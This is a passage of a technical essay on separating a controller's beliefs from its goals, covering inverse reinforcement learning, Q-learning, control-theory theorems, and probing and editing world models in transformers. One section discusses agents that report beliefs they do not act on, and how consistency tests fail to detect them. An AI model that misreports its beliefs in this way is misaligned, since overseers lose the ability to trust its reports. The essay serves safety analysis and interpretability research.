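Their main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out that planner, even though it looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so no program for it can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a few extra lines turn a program for π into one for an absurd pair that also fits. One such pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that always outputs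 π. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.

Reversing the signs of both the scores and the planner's choice also adds almost no complexity. A planner that picks the best-scoring action when collisions are penalised produces the same driving as one that picks the worst-scoring action when collisions are rewarded.

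These results depend on a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture and support it with evidence that people have many intricate biases. The conjecture may not hold for a simple braking controller.

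The theorem separates the reward from everything else, so false beliefs go into the planner along with bad reasoning, whereas STAMP separates beliefs from everything else. The theorem does cover the two cars, since Controller A has the right costs and a faulty planner while Controller B has the wrong costs. It has no bearing on whether a planner's fault is a false belief or bad reasoning. However, a similar argument applies to STAMP's division. If the control algorithm can use the raw inputs, any process model is compatible with any behaviour, because the algorithm could ignore the model.

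Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to reason. An analyst has to supply such assumptions too, because observation alone won't provide them.

### When the controller stores only the product

So far the argument has concerned an observer who sees only behaviour. For some learned controllers, looking inside would not help much either. Q-learning is a standard way to train a controller by trial and error. It learns a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the controller takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the Bellman equation that the correct numbers satisfy:

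Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and β discounts later rewards. The sum runs over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. The right side combines a prediction (p) with a judgement of worth (r and the later Q values), and only the combined result appears on the left.

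The training procedure does not need p at all. After each trial, it adjusts the stored number by a small step, of size α:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + β × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)].

The procedure uses each reward and next state once, then discards them. If it tries every action in every state often enough, and its updates shrink at a suitable rate, the stored numbers converge to the correct ones for whatever environment supplied the trials.

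Suppose developers train the braking controller in a simulator. For simplicity, every stop carries a penalty of 5, whether or not it was needed, and the outcome is immediate, so there is no discounting. The value of driving on is then minus the collision probability times the collision penalty.

| Simulator | Chance of collision | Penalty | Q(drive on) | Q(brake) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
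| Correct | 10% | 100 | −10 | −5 | Brake |
| Pedestrians step out too rarely | 4% | 100 | −4 | −5 | Drive on |
| Penalty is too small | 10% | 40 | −4 | −5 | Drive on |

The two faulty simulators produce identical controllers. An engineer who inspected either controller would find the values −4 and −5, but couldn't tell whether the 4 came from 0.04 × 100 or 0.1 × 40. The engineer could find out only from the training records, by comparing the simulated pedestrians with real ones and checking the penalty. A neural network that estimates Q from camera images may compute something like the chance of a collision as an intermediate step, but the Bellman equation does not guarantee this.

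Rawat and Rust use a count to explain why behaviour alone doesn't identify the rewards and beliefs behind it. A policy for 10 states and 2 actions has 10 free numbers, since the probability of one action fixes the other. By their count, the discount β, rewards and beliefs behind it have 211. They also describe a family of reward functions that all lead to the same policy, formed by adding β × Σ h(s′) × p(s′ | s, a) − h(s) to the reward for any function h of the state. But if the transition probabilities change, controllers with these rewards can start to behave differently. Two explanations may therefore fit all of a car's past driving and still give different predictions for a new city.

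### Assuming that the beliefs are correct

Economists most often remedy this by assuming that agents' beliefs match reality, an assumption called rational expectations. The analyst can then estimate p from data and, given some further assumptions, solve for the rewards. Rawat and Rust report a result by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards up to a constant.

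This is a poor assumption for an accident investigation, because it rules out process model flaws from the start. An investigator who applied it to Controller A would conclude that the car gave too little weight to avoiding collisions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) demonstrates the same mistake with people who misunderstand how a system responds to them. Standard methods inferred the wrong goals because they assumed that these people understood the system. The paper corrected this by first estimating people's beliefs about the system, then using those beliefs to infer their goals.

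*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study by Aguirregabiria and Magesan of the number of stores that McDonald's and Burger King opened in the UK. They found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they assumed unbiased beliefs, they underestimated the effects of competition. To separate beliefs from payoffs, they needed a variable that they could safely leave out of part of the model, as well as reliable estimates of the beliefs at two values of that variable.

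An analyst can instead assume that the goals are known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. By assuming that goal and restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could estimate how servers believe the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

### A second task that uses the same belief

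For the two cars, a second decision that depends on the same odds serves the same purpose as a known goal. Suppose each car also saves a video clip for its developers to study when a pedestrian seems likely to step out. If missing a clip is 20 times as bad as saving a useless one, the car should save the clip when the odds exceed 1/20, or 0.05. Both controllers apply this threshold correctly.

| At true odds of 1/9 | Controller A | Controller B |
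|---|---|---|
| Believed odds | 0.044 | 0.111 |
| Ratio for braking | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Brakes | No | No |
| Ratio for saving a clip | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Saves the clip | No | Yes |

Saving clips shows which flaw is present only because the ratio for that task is known. If that ratio is an unknown s, an observer can measure two thresholds, r/k for braking and s/k for clips, but has three unknowns, k, r and s. Each further task adds one threshold and one unknown, so the unknowns always outnumber the thresholds by one. The observer therefore has to know at least one of the ratios independently of the behaviour.

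The second task must also avoid the value that is in doubt. Suppose the task is deciding whether to sound the horn, where a needless warning counts as a loss of 1 and a missed one as a loss of 20 because of the harm to the pedestrian. If Controller B gives harm to pedestrians only 40% of its proper weight in every task, it will treat the 20 as 8 and sound the horn only when the true odds exceed 1/8, or 0.125. Controller A will use the horn at the same true odds, so the two cars will again be indistinguishable.

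The most important assumption is that the same belief serves both tasks. Decision theorists usually take this for granted, since a rational person's opinion about an event should not depend on what is at stake. But a neural network could develop one estimate of the odds for braking and another for saving clips. If the braking estimate were too low and the clip estimate correct, the car would save the clip and fail to brake, just like Controller B. Engineers would then blame the decision rule, although the fault was in the braking estimate.

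Further tasks can test this assumption if their stakes are known. Each task gives a separate estimate of k. If the estimates agree, a single belief describes the controller well, at least for those tasks. If they disagree, the controller may have several beliefs, or the engineers may be wrong about some of the stakes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They found that one inferred belief predicted the most capable models' decisions well at several stakes, but predicted weaker models' decisions less well.

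Coherent choices are weaker evidence than they may appear. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a test of whether a single belief and a single utility function could together explain all of a model's choices. The test can detect a model whose choices fit no such pair, but a controller with a consistent false belief could pass, as could one with consistent but misplaced priorities.

### Reported beliefs and changed rewards

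A more direct approach is to have the controller display its estimate of the odds that a pedestrian will step out. If Controller A displayed odds of 0.044 in situations where the actual odds are 0.111, engineers would see the error at once. But they would have to assume that the displayed number determines when the car brakes.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) establishes how far an observer can test whether an agent acts on the belief it reports, without knowing what the agent values. It considers agents that tend to choose actions with higher expected utility, possibly with some randomness. If such an agent acts on its reported belief, two conditions must hold. Once an observer knows the reported belief, the agent's action should give no further information about the true outcome. And as the reported probability of an event rises, the agent's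 choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the event happens. The paper proves that there are no other conditions to test, because if both hold, some near-rational agent that really has the reported belief would behave identically.

To get this result, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that an action's value depends on the true state and not directly on the input. Without that restriction, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent values whatever it does for each input.

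Even so, the two conditions do not resolve the ambiguity about the cars. Suppose that Controller A acts on odds of 0.044 but displays 0.111, and always distorts the displayed odds in the same way. Its actions add no information beyond the display, and it brakes more readily as the displayed odds rise, so it passes both tests. An observer could not tell it from Controller B, which really has the displayed odds but uses the wrong ratio. Any display that rises and falls with the real belief would pass, however wrong its scale. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing is closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it. Smolin and Wilder's method has the same limitation, because it uses the model's reported probability to set the scale of the inferred belief.

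The remaining option is to change the rewards and see what happens. If we set the collision penalty to 60 in both faulty simulators and retrain, the two controllers behave differently. Where pedestrians step out too rarely, driving on now has a value of −0.04 × 60 = −2.4, which is better than the −5 for braking, so the controller drives on. Where the penalty used to be too small, driving on has a value of −0.1 × 60 = −6, so the controller brakes. This works because the new penalty replaces the old one. Doubling both penalties would have given −8 in each case, so both controllers would have braked and we could not have told the flaws apart.

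Retraining a large network may change its beliefs as well as its values, which would spoil the comparison. Some controllers accept the costs as an input, so engineers can vary them without retraining, but the engineers must then assume that the controller applies the costs as stated. If Controller B multiplied every cost ratio it received by 2.5, it would still match Controller A at every setting. Smolin and Wilder found a similar failure in weaker language models, whose decision thresholds shifted depending on whether the same stakes appeared as a bet, a pair of costs or a target probability.

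Recent theory still needs such assumptions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that without them, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour, even in principle. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) offers one of the more hopeful results, for people who find it costly to gather information before they choose. In a simplified version without hidden differences between people, an analyst who has recovered their utilities and their cost of information can also recover their prior beliefs, including false ones. But an analyst who knows nothing about those beliefs can recover only certain features of one of the utilities, so full recovery seems to require knowing part of the answer in advance. *General agents contain world models* (2025) derives a model of the environment from an agent's policy alone, but it takes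 the agent's goals as given, and the recovered model approximates the real environment and may not be the one the agent uses.

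## Whether a competent controller must contain a model of what it controls

An analyst can't separate a controller's beliefs from its goals by behaviour alone, but a controller may need some model of what it controls to do its job well. If every controller that could hold a tank at its level had to contain some model of the tank, an analyst would know in advance that there was a process model to look for. Researchers have been trying to prove something of this kind since 1970. Their theorems give good reason to think that competent controllers carry information about what they control, but much less reason to think that this information is separate from the decision logic.

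### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), the basis for Leveson's condition that a controller must be or contain a model. In their setting, a system's state s and a regulator's action a together produce an outcome z = ψ(s, a). An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how spread out they are and is zero if the same outcome always occurs. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule a = h(s), so the state fully determines the action.

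The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. If it always took the action whose outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and their entropy would be lower, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that picks at random in one of them produces one outcome five-sixths of the time and another the rest of the time, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. Without the random choice, the outcome is always the same and the entropy is zero.

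Critics object that "model" means very little here. The handbrake of a parked car does the same thing in every state and always produces the same outcome, so it would count as a model of the car. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350°F would meet it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the state, so it does not need to infer it. Conant and Ashby accept that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they consider these needlessly complex.

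The theorem is an odd basis for the process model, because the rule h maps situations to actions, which is what a control algorithm does in STAMP. The theorem therefore doesn't support a physical, causal or descriptive separation between the control algorithm and the process model.

Wentworth's repair is more useful. The regulator first sees some data and stores a summary of it. It later learns which problem it has to solve, and must act using the summary. Wentworth assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as possible. He also assumes that the possible problems are varied enough that any two different sets of beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one problem. Under these assumptions, the summary must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data. Leaving out a difference in those probabilities would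 make the regulator get some problem wrong, and storing anything more would waste space.

This gives beliefs a separate location, so it supports physical separation. But the conditions are demanding, because few trained networks have to store as little as possible, and an emergency brake's task is much the same every time.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a working copy of whatever generates them.

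Suppose a tank leaks 1 cm per step and each unit of command adds 1 cm. A controller that commands half the current shortfall will settle 2 cm below the target, where it adds just enough to replace the leak. If the controller also adds 0.1 times the sum of past shortfalls, the level returns to the target and the sum settles at 10, since 0.1 × 10 replaces the leak. The sum then stays constant, as the leak does, and in that sense it copies the leak. To cancel a sinusoidal disturbance, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

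Unlike the good regulator theorem, this principle requires something inside the controller to behave like something outside it. However, the controller only has to copy the disturbance, not the tank, and the principle covers only perfect regulation. An engineer could work out the leak from the stored sum, so the principle gives some support to descriptive separation. It doesn't support physical separation, because the number that represents the leak is also part of the command.

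### An estimator and a feedback law

The separation principle comes closest to the division that STAMP describes. It applies to linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, which penalize errors and commands in proportion to their squares. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, write the best controller for such a system as an estimator, the Kalman filter, followed by a feedback law that multiplies the estimate by a fixed schedule of gains.

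A tank with one variable is enough to show both parts. Let x be the height of the water above its target in centimetres, a the command, and y the next sensor reading:

x_new = x + a + w, and y = x_new + v.

Here w is a random inflow or outflow with a variance of 1, and v is a sensor error with a variance of 12. Each step costs x² + 2a². If m is the controller's estimate of x, the controller with the lowest average cost in the long run is

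m_new = (m + a) + 0.25 × [y − (m + a)], and then a_new = −0.5 × m_new.

The first equation predicts the level from the previous estimate and command, then moves that prediction a quarter of the way towards the sensor reading. If the controller estimates that the water is 4 cm too high, it commands −2 and predicts a level of 2. If the sensor then reads 6, the new estimate is 3 and the next command is −1.5. These two equations are the U and A of the brake computer, except that U now also uses the previous estimate and command.

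The average cost per step can be written as 2 plus four times the average of (a + 0.5x)², so a controller that measured x exactly would command −0.5x. The real controller has only the estimate m, whose error is unrelated to anything the controller could calculate from its data. The average of (a + 0.5x)² is therefore the average of (a + 0.5m)² plus a quarter of the error's variance. Commands can't change that variance, because the estimate already accounts for them. The controller minimizes the cost by setting a = −0.5m, which makes the first term zero. The error's variance is 3, so the minimum average cost is 5, of which 2 comes from the random flows and 3 from the error in estimating the level.

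Georgiou and Lindquist warn that early work on the separation principle often assumed without proof that commands can't affect the estimation error. This is hard to prove in continuous time. They also extend the principle to some non-Gaussian noise. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) attributes the principle to linearity and quadratic costs, and treats Gaussian noise as only making the estimate easier to calculate.

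In this form, much of the controller is causally separable. If a better sensor cuts the error variance from 12 to 2, the 0.25 in the estimator becomes 0.5 and the feedback law stays the same. If the penalty on commands triples, the 0.5 in the feedback law becomes a third and the estimator stays the same. But if a new valve is twice as strong, both equations change: the estimator must predict m + 2a, and the gain in the feedback law falls to about 0.37. Even in the best-behaved case in control theory, then, both halves of the controller contain the part of the process model that describes how the process responds to commands.

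### The same controller without an estimate

Nothing forces an engineer, or a training procedure, to build the controller in two parts. Substituting one equation into the other gives

a_new = 0.375a − 0.125y.

After a command of −2 and a reading of 6, this rule also commands −1.5. It always gives the same commands as the two-part controller, but it stores only its last command and has no variable for the level. An analyst could still recover the estimate as −2a, so the rule keeps descriptive separation, but it loses physical separation because one stored number serves as both estimate and command. Training that scored only behaviour would not favour either version.

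As with the gain K in the simpler tank controller, different beliefs and goals can lead to the same rule. A designer who thought the sensor's error variance was 2 and gave commands a weight of 12 in the cost would also arrive at this rule, because those choices only swap the two gains, which leaves the coefficients, (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.5) and 0.25 × 0.5, unchanged.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) notes that classical results of this kind show an optimal controller can work by forming beliefs and acting on them, but not that it must.

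### When actions carry information

The tank controller's commands did not affect how accurately it could estimate the level. In what engineers call dual control, actions also gather information, and the neat division no longer holds. Suppose a technician may have wired the valve backwards, and the controller assigns each possibility a probability of one half. The average effect of any command is then zero. A controller that treated this average as the true effect would never move the valve, so it would never get evidence about the wiring. A better controller would make a small test movement, even with the water at the right level.

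The best command now depends on how uncertain the controller is as well as on its best guess. We can still describe the controller as a belief followed by a decision if the belief is a full set of probabilities, which Nayebi notes is enough for optimal control of a partly hidden system. But engineers must now consider what the decision rule will do when they design the estimator. An investigator who saw only the test movement might mistake it for a bad decision.

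In 1968 Witsenhausen found a different kind of failure in a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) describes the set-up. One controller sees the starting state exactly and can shift it, at a cost of k² times the square of the shift. A second controller sees the shifted state with added noise of variance 1, and can subtract any amount from that state at no cost. The total cost is the first controller's cost plus the square of whatever remains.

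In the classic example, the starting state has a standard deviation of 5 and k is 0.2. The best pair of linear rules has a cost of about 0.96. *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2025) describes Witsenhausen's alternative, in which the first controller moves every state to one of two points. If it moves positive states to +5 and negative states to −5, the cost is about 0.40, because the noise rarely makes one point look like the other. Lu and Li have proved exactly when linear rules are best. For a standard deviation of 5, k must be at least about 1.98. Below that, every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear, and no formula from a very broad class can describe it exactly.

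The first controller has no uncertainty about the state. Its action is complicated because it also has to convey information to the second controller. The second controller still estimates and then acts, but its estimates are right only if its process model includes the first controller's control algorithm. If engineers retrained the first controller to leave the state alone, the second would still interpret a reading of +2 as +5. A change to one controller's decision logic can therefore make another controller's estimates wrong. STAMP's control structures have many controllers that act on the same process, so this dependence may matter more in practice than the mathematics suggests.

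### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models*, a more recent paper by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, assumes competence at many tasks instead of perfect control of one process. The agent accepts goals as instructions and can see the whole state of its environment, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another. A goal may be a chain of up to n sub-goals, and the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

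A researcher can extract a probability from the agent by offering it a choice between two tasks. Suppose we want to know p, the probability that a car skids when it brakes hard on a certain wet bend. The agent presses button A or B, then brakes hard on the bend ten times. If it pressed A, it must skid at most r times, and if it pressed B, it must skid more than r times. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two skids is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore presses B when r is 2 and A when r is 3, and the researcher can infer from this switch that p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

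The error in each estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With 100 attempts at the bend, n is 201. If δ is 0.1 and p is 0.3, the error is at most about 0.05. If p is 0.001, the bound is about 0.003, three times the probability. Accidents often result from rare transitions, and Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents need not learn these.

They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, because it can select the best action directly. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer chains of sub-goals.

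*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can reveal what it knows through its first choice alone and otherwise move at random. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent might not need to know the underlying world.

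These results support descriptive separation for agents that are good at many goals. But as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose engineers stored a perfect planner's action for every goal and every history in a table, then deleted the planner. The extraction procedure would recover the same model from the table, because it uses only the agent's choices. But the table would have no entry for the chance of a skid, so an engineer correcting that chance would have to recalculate actions throughout the table.

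The theorem is also of limited help after an accident, because it assumes a competent agent and recovers an approximately true model from it, whereas an investigator is looking for the false model behind a failure. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, true or false, but it assumes that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it. Neither version could be used on an Autobrake that accepts only one goal.

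### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of Conant and Ashby's claim that applies to every good regulator. In their version, the model comes from how an observer chooses to interpret the regulator.

The observer decides which combinations of the controller's internal state and the environment's state count as good. The controller is a good regulator if there is a set R of good combinations that the system never leaves once it has entered. The observer can then say that a controller in a given internal state believes the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with it. For example, if R pairs "heater on" with temperatures from 18 to 21°C, the observer can say that a thermostat with its heater on believes the room is in that range.

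Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the controller does and senses, because the system never leaves R. They also prove that the controller always believes its goal is met, because R contains only good combinations.

The model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and stress that a different choice of goal or R would give the same object different beliefs.

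This is a pure form of descriptive separation, but it would be a poor way to sort flaws. Suppose a controller with such a set R fails. Since the system can't leave R once it has entered, it must have been outside R all along. The environment was therefore in a state that, under this interpretation, the controller believed impossible. Every failure then counts as a flaw in the process model, and none as a flaw in the control algorithm. Another interpretation could classify the failure differently, but the observer's choice of interpretation would still determine the classification.

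### What has to be in memory

Two papers from 2026 are more informative about the inside of a controller because they concern its memory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that may face different conditions but isn't told which. Suppose two roads look identical at a certain bend, but one is wet and calls for hard braking, while the other is icy and calls for gentle braking. On the icy road, the car detected its tyres slipping before it reached the bend. If the car does well on both roads, its memory at the bend must differ between them. Otherwise it would have the same view and the same memory on both, so it would brake the same way and be wrong on one.

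They also calculate that the memories must differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For each road, η is the agent's overall shortfall from the best possible performance, divided by the loss from braking wrongly at the bend, after adjusting for the chance of getting there and the delay. If η₁ and η₂ are both 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8.

Nayebi reaches a similar conclusion from an agent's average performance on bets about what it will observe after a given series of actions. If one side of a bet has an 80% chance of winning, an agent that achieves 97% of the best possible success rate chooses the wrong side 4% of the time. An agent that does well on many such bets therefore can't confuse histories that call for different bets. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test.

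These results place the necessary information in the controller's memory, which Richens and colleagues' theorem does not do. But the car could meet Yamin and colleagues' condition by remembering either a belief, such as "the road is icy", or a decision already made, such as "brake gently at the next bend". The tank controller that stored only its last command is much like the second case. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that if the memory also contains enough to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of test goals, it is possible to decode from it how the environment responds to actions. An instruction to brake gently would not be enough to make those predictions, but a controller with a single task might store nothing more. To find out what the car stores, an engineer could alter the memory and check whether the car also steers and accelerates as it should on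 ice.

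## Experiments that read and edit a network's model of its surroundings

Researchers have edited the beliefs stored in networks trained on board games, simulated journeys and text, then checked how the networks behaved. Some edits to the activations, which hold beliefs about the present state, have been precise enough that the network then did roughly what an unchanged decision rule would do with the new belief. Researchers can also edit the weights, which hold knowledge of how the world works, but less precisely. Some networks that predict well seem to lack the knowledge one would expect them to have.

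### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read something from a network's activations. For a learned Autobrake, they would record the activations h during many simulated landings, label each recording "on the ground" or "in the air", and fit a formula such as

p(on the ground) = σ(v · h + c).

Here v contains one number for each activation, c is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on landings outside its training data, the activations contain the information. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, can detect more complicated patterns than this linear one.

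A probe can accurately read information that the network does not use. The activations in a network's first layers contain nearly everything in a camera image, including the number plate of a parked car. A powerful enough probe could read the plate even if the later layers made no use of it. An investigator who relied on a probe might therefore conclude that a car had detected a pedestrian but responded wrongly, when the information never reached the part of the network that controls the brakes. The investigator would then report a control algorithm flaw instead of a process model flaw.

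An intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe can read. The researcher stops the calculation partway, changes the activations so that they represent "in the air" instead of "on the ground", and lets the remaining layers finish. In the notation of the brake computer, this replaces m with m′ and tests whether the output is A(m′), the command that suits "in the air". Damaging a network almost anywhere will change its output, so a change alone isn't enough, and random edits of a similar size make a useful comparison.

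Editing activations affects only the current run. To change what a network does on every run, researchers have to change its weights, usually by training it further (fine-tuning).

### The Othello network

The best-known experiment used Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in 20 million random games. The transformer had eight layers and roughly 25 million weights. Its training data listed only the squares played in each game and did not include the board or the rules.

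After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% or so for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh layer. Their error rate on the random network was still about 26%, so the probes were not simply computing the board themselves.

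The linear probes failed because they classified each disc by colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same network and found that linear probes work if they instead classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Researchers can easily miss what a network represents if they probe for the wrong categories.

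Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat this at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise take in information about the original board from unedited activations. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors. If its predictions had stayed the same, the average would have been 2.68.

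In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce. Predictions after the edit averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 for unchanged predictions. These cases are stronger evidence because the network can't have learned from examples what to do on boards that never occur. Its later layers must apply something like general rules to whatever board the activations represent. This is good evidence of causal separation, because the rest of the network responded correctly when Li and colleagues changed its representation of the current board.

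However, this network has very little decision logic to separate from its process model. It does not select moves in order to win, and even the rules it applies to the board arguably belong to the process model, because which moves are legal is a fact about Othello.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the reading experiments with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled boards. The models had learned similar board features, so an internal board is not specific to one model design.

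### Beliefs that are probabilities

The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, so the network has nothing to be uncertain about. Most controllers have to estimate a state they can't see, as the tank controller did with its noisy sensor. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) examined transformers trained on strings of symbols from processes with hidden states. One of these processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states. An ideal observer would hold a probability b for each state and update it after every symbol:

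new b(j) ∝ Σ b(i) × P(next state is j and this symbol appears | state i),

where the sum runs over the possible previous states i, and ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible Mess3 strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers knew the process, so they could calculate the correct point for every string. They then found a linear projection from the transformer's final activations to the triangle, and the projected activations closely reproduced the fractal.

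The transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol, on data that did not include the hidden states. Its activations still contained something close to the ideal belief about those states, including how uncertain that belief should be. This is encouraging for a safety analyst, because a controller that brakes too late may have the right best guess but too much confidence in it. However, the experiment only read the activations, so it doesn't show that changing the belief would change the predictions to match.

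### A wrong map or a lost taxi

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the usual tests make networks look better informed than they are. Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes nearly all legal moves because columns are rarely full. With 1,000 rows, it picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

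Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests that compare continuations several moves long. A network passes the compression test if it allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and the distinction test if it allows different continuations after histories that lead to different states. They applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, with the city represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast".

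| Journeys used in training | Legal next turns | Probe identifies the intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the routes that the random-walk network produced, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over one another. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

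The networks became less reliable when forced to take detours. The network trained on shortest routes normally produced a valid route 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues made it take its least preferred legal turn at 1% of steps, this fell to 66%, and at 10% of steps to 6%. The random-walk network handled detours much better, but it still produced a valid route only 51% of the time when they occurred at 75% of steps. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. In STAMP's terms, the networks' process models were wrong about how the process works.

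Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the 1.5-billion-weight random-walk network and reached a different diagnosis. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations recorded while the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern, u(v). By comparing new activations with these averages, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

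They then edited the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn from its destination. Another intersection, T, is also one turn away but requires a different turn. The researchers changed the activations h to

h′ = h + 1.5 × u(T) − 1.5 × u(X),

and checked whether the network now chose the turn that would be correct from T. It did so in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. In a larger set of tests, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections tested.

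The network also represented the streets fairly accurately. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a turn as input, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so they overlap. When the taxi has been on a long journey and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its true position weakens and interference from other intersections grows. The network then treats the taxi as though it were somewhere else and makes a turn that is legal there, which sends the taxi down a street that doesn't exist. On this account, the network's map is mostly right, and the mistake is in where it places the taxi on that map.

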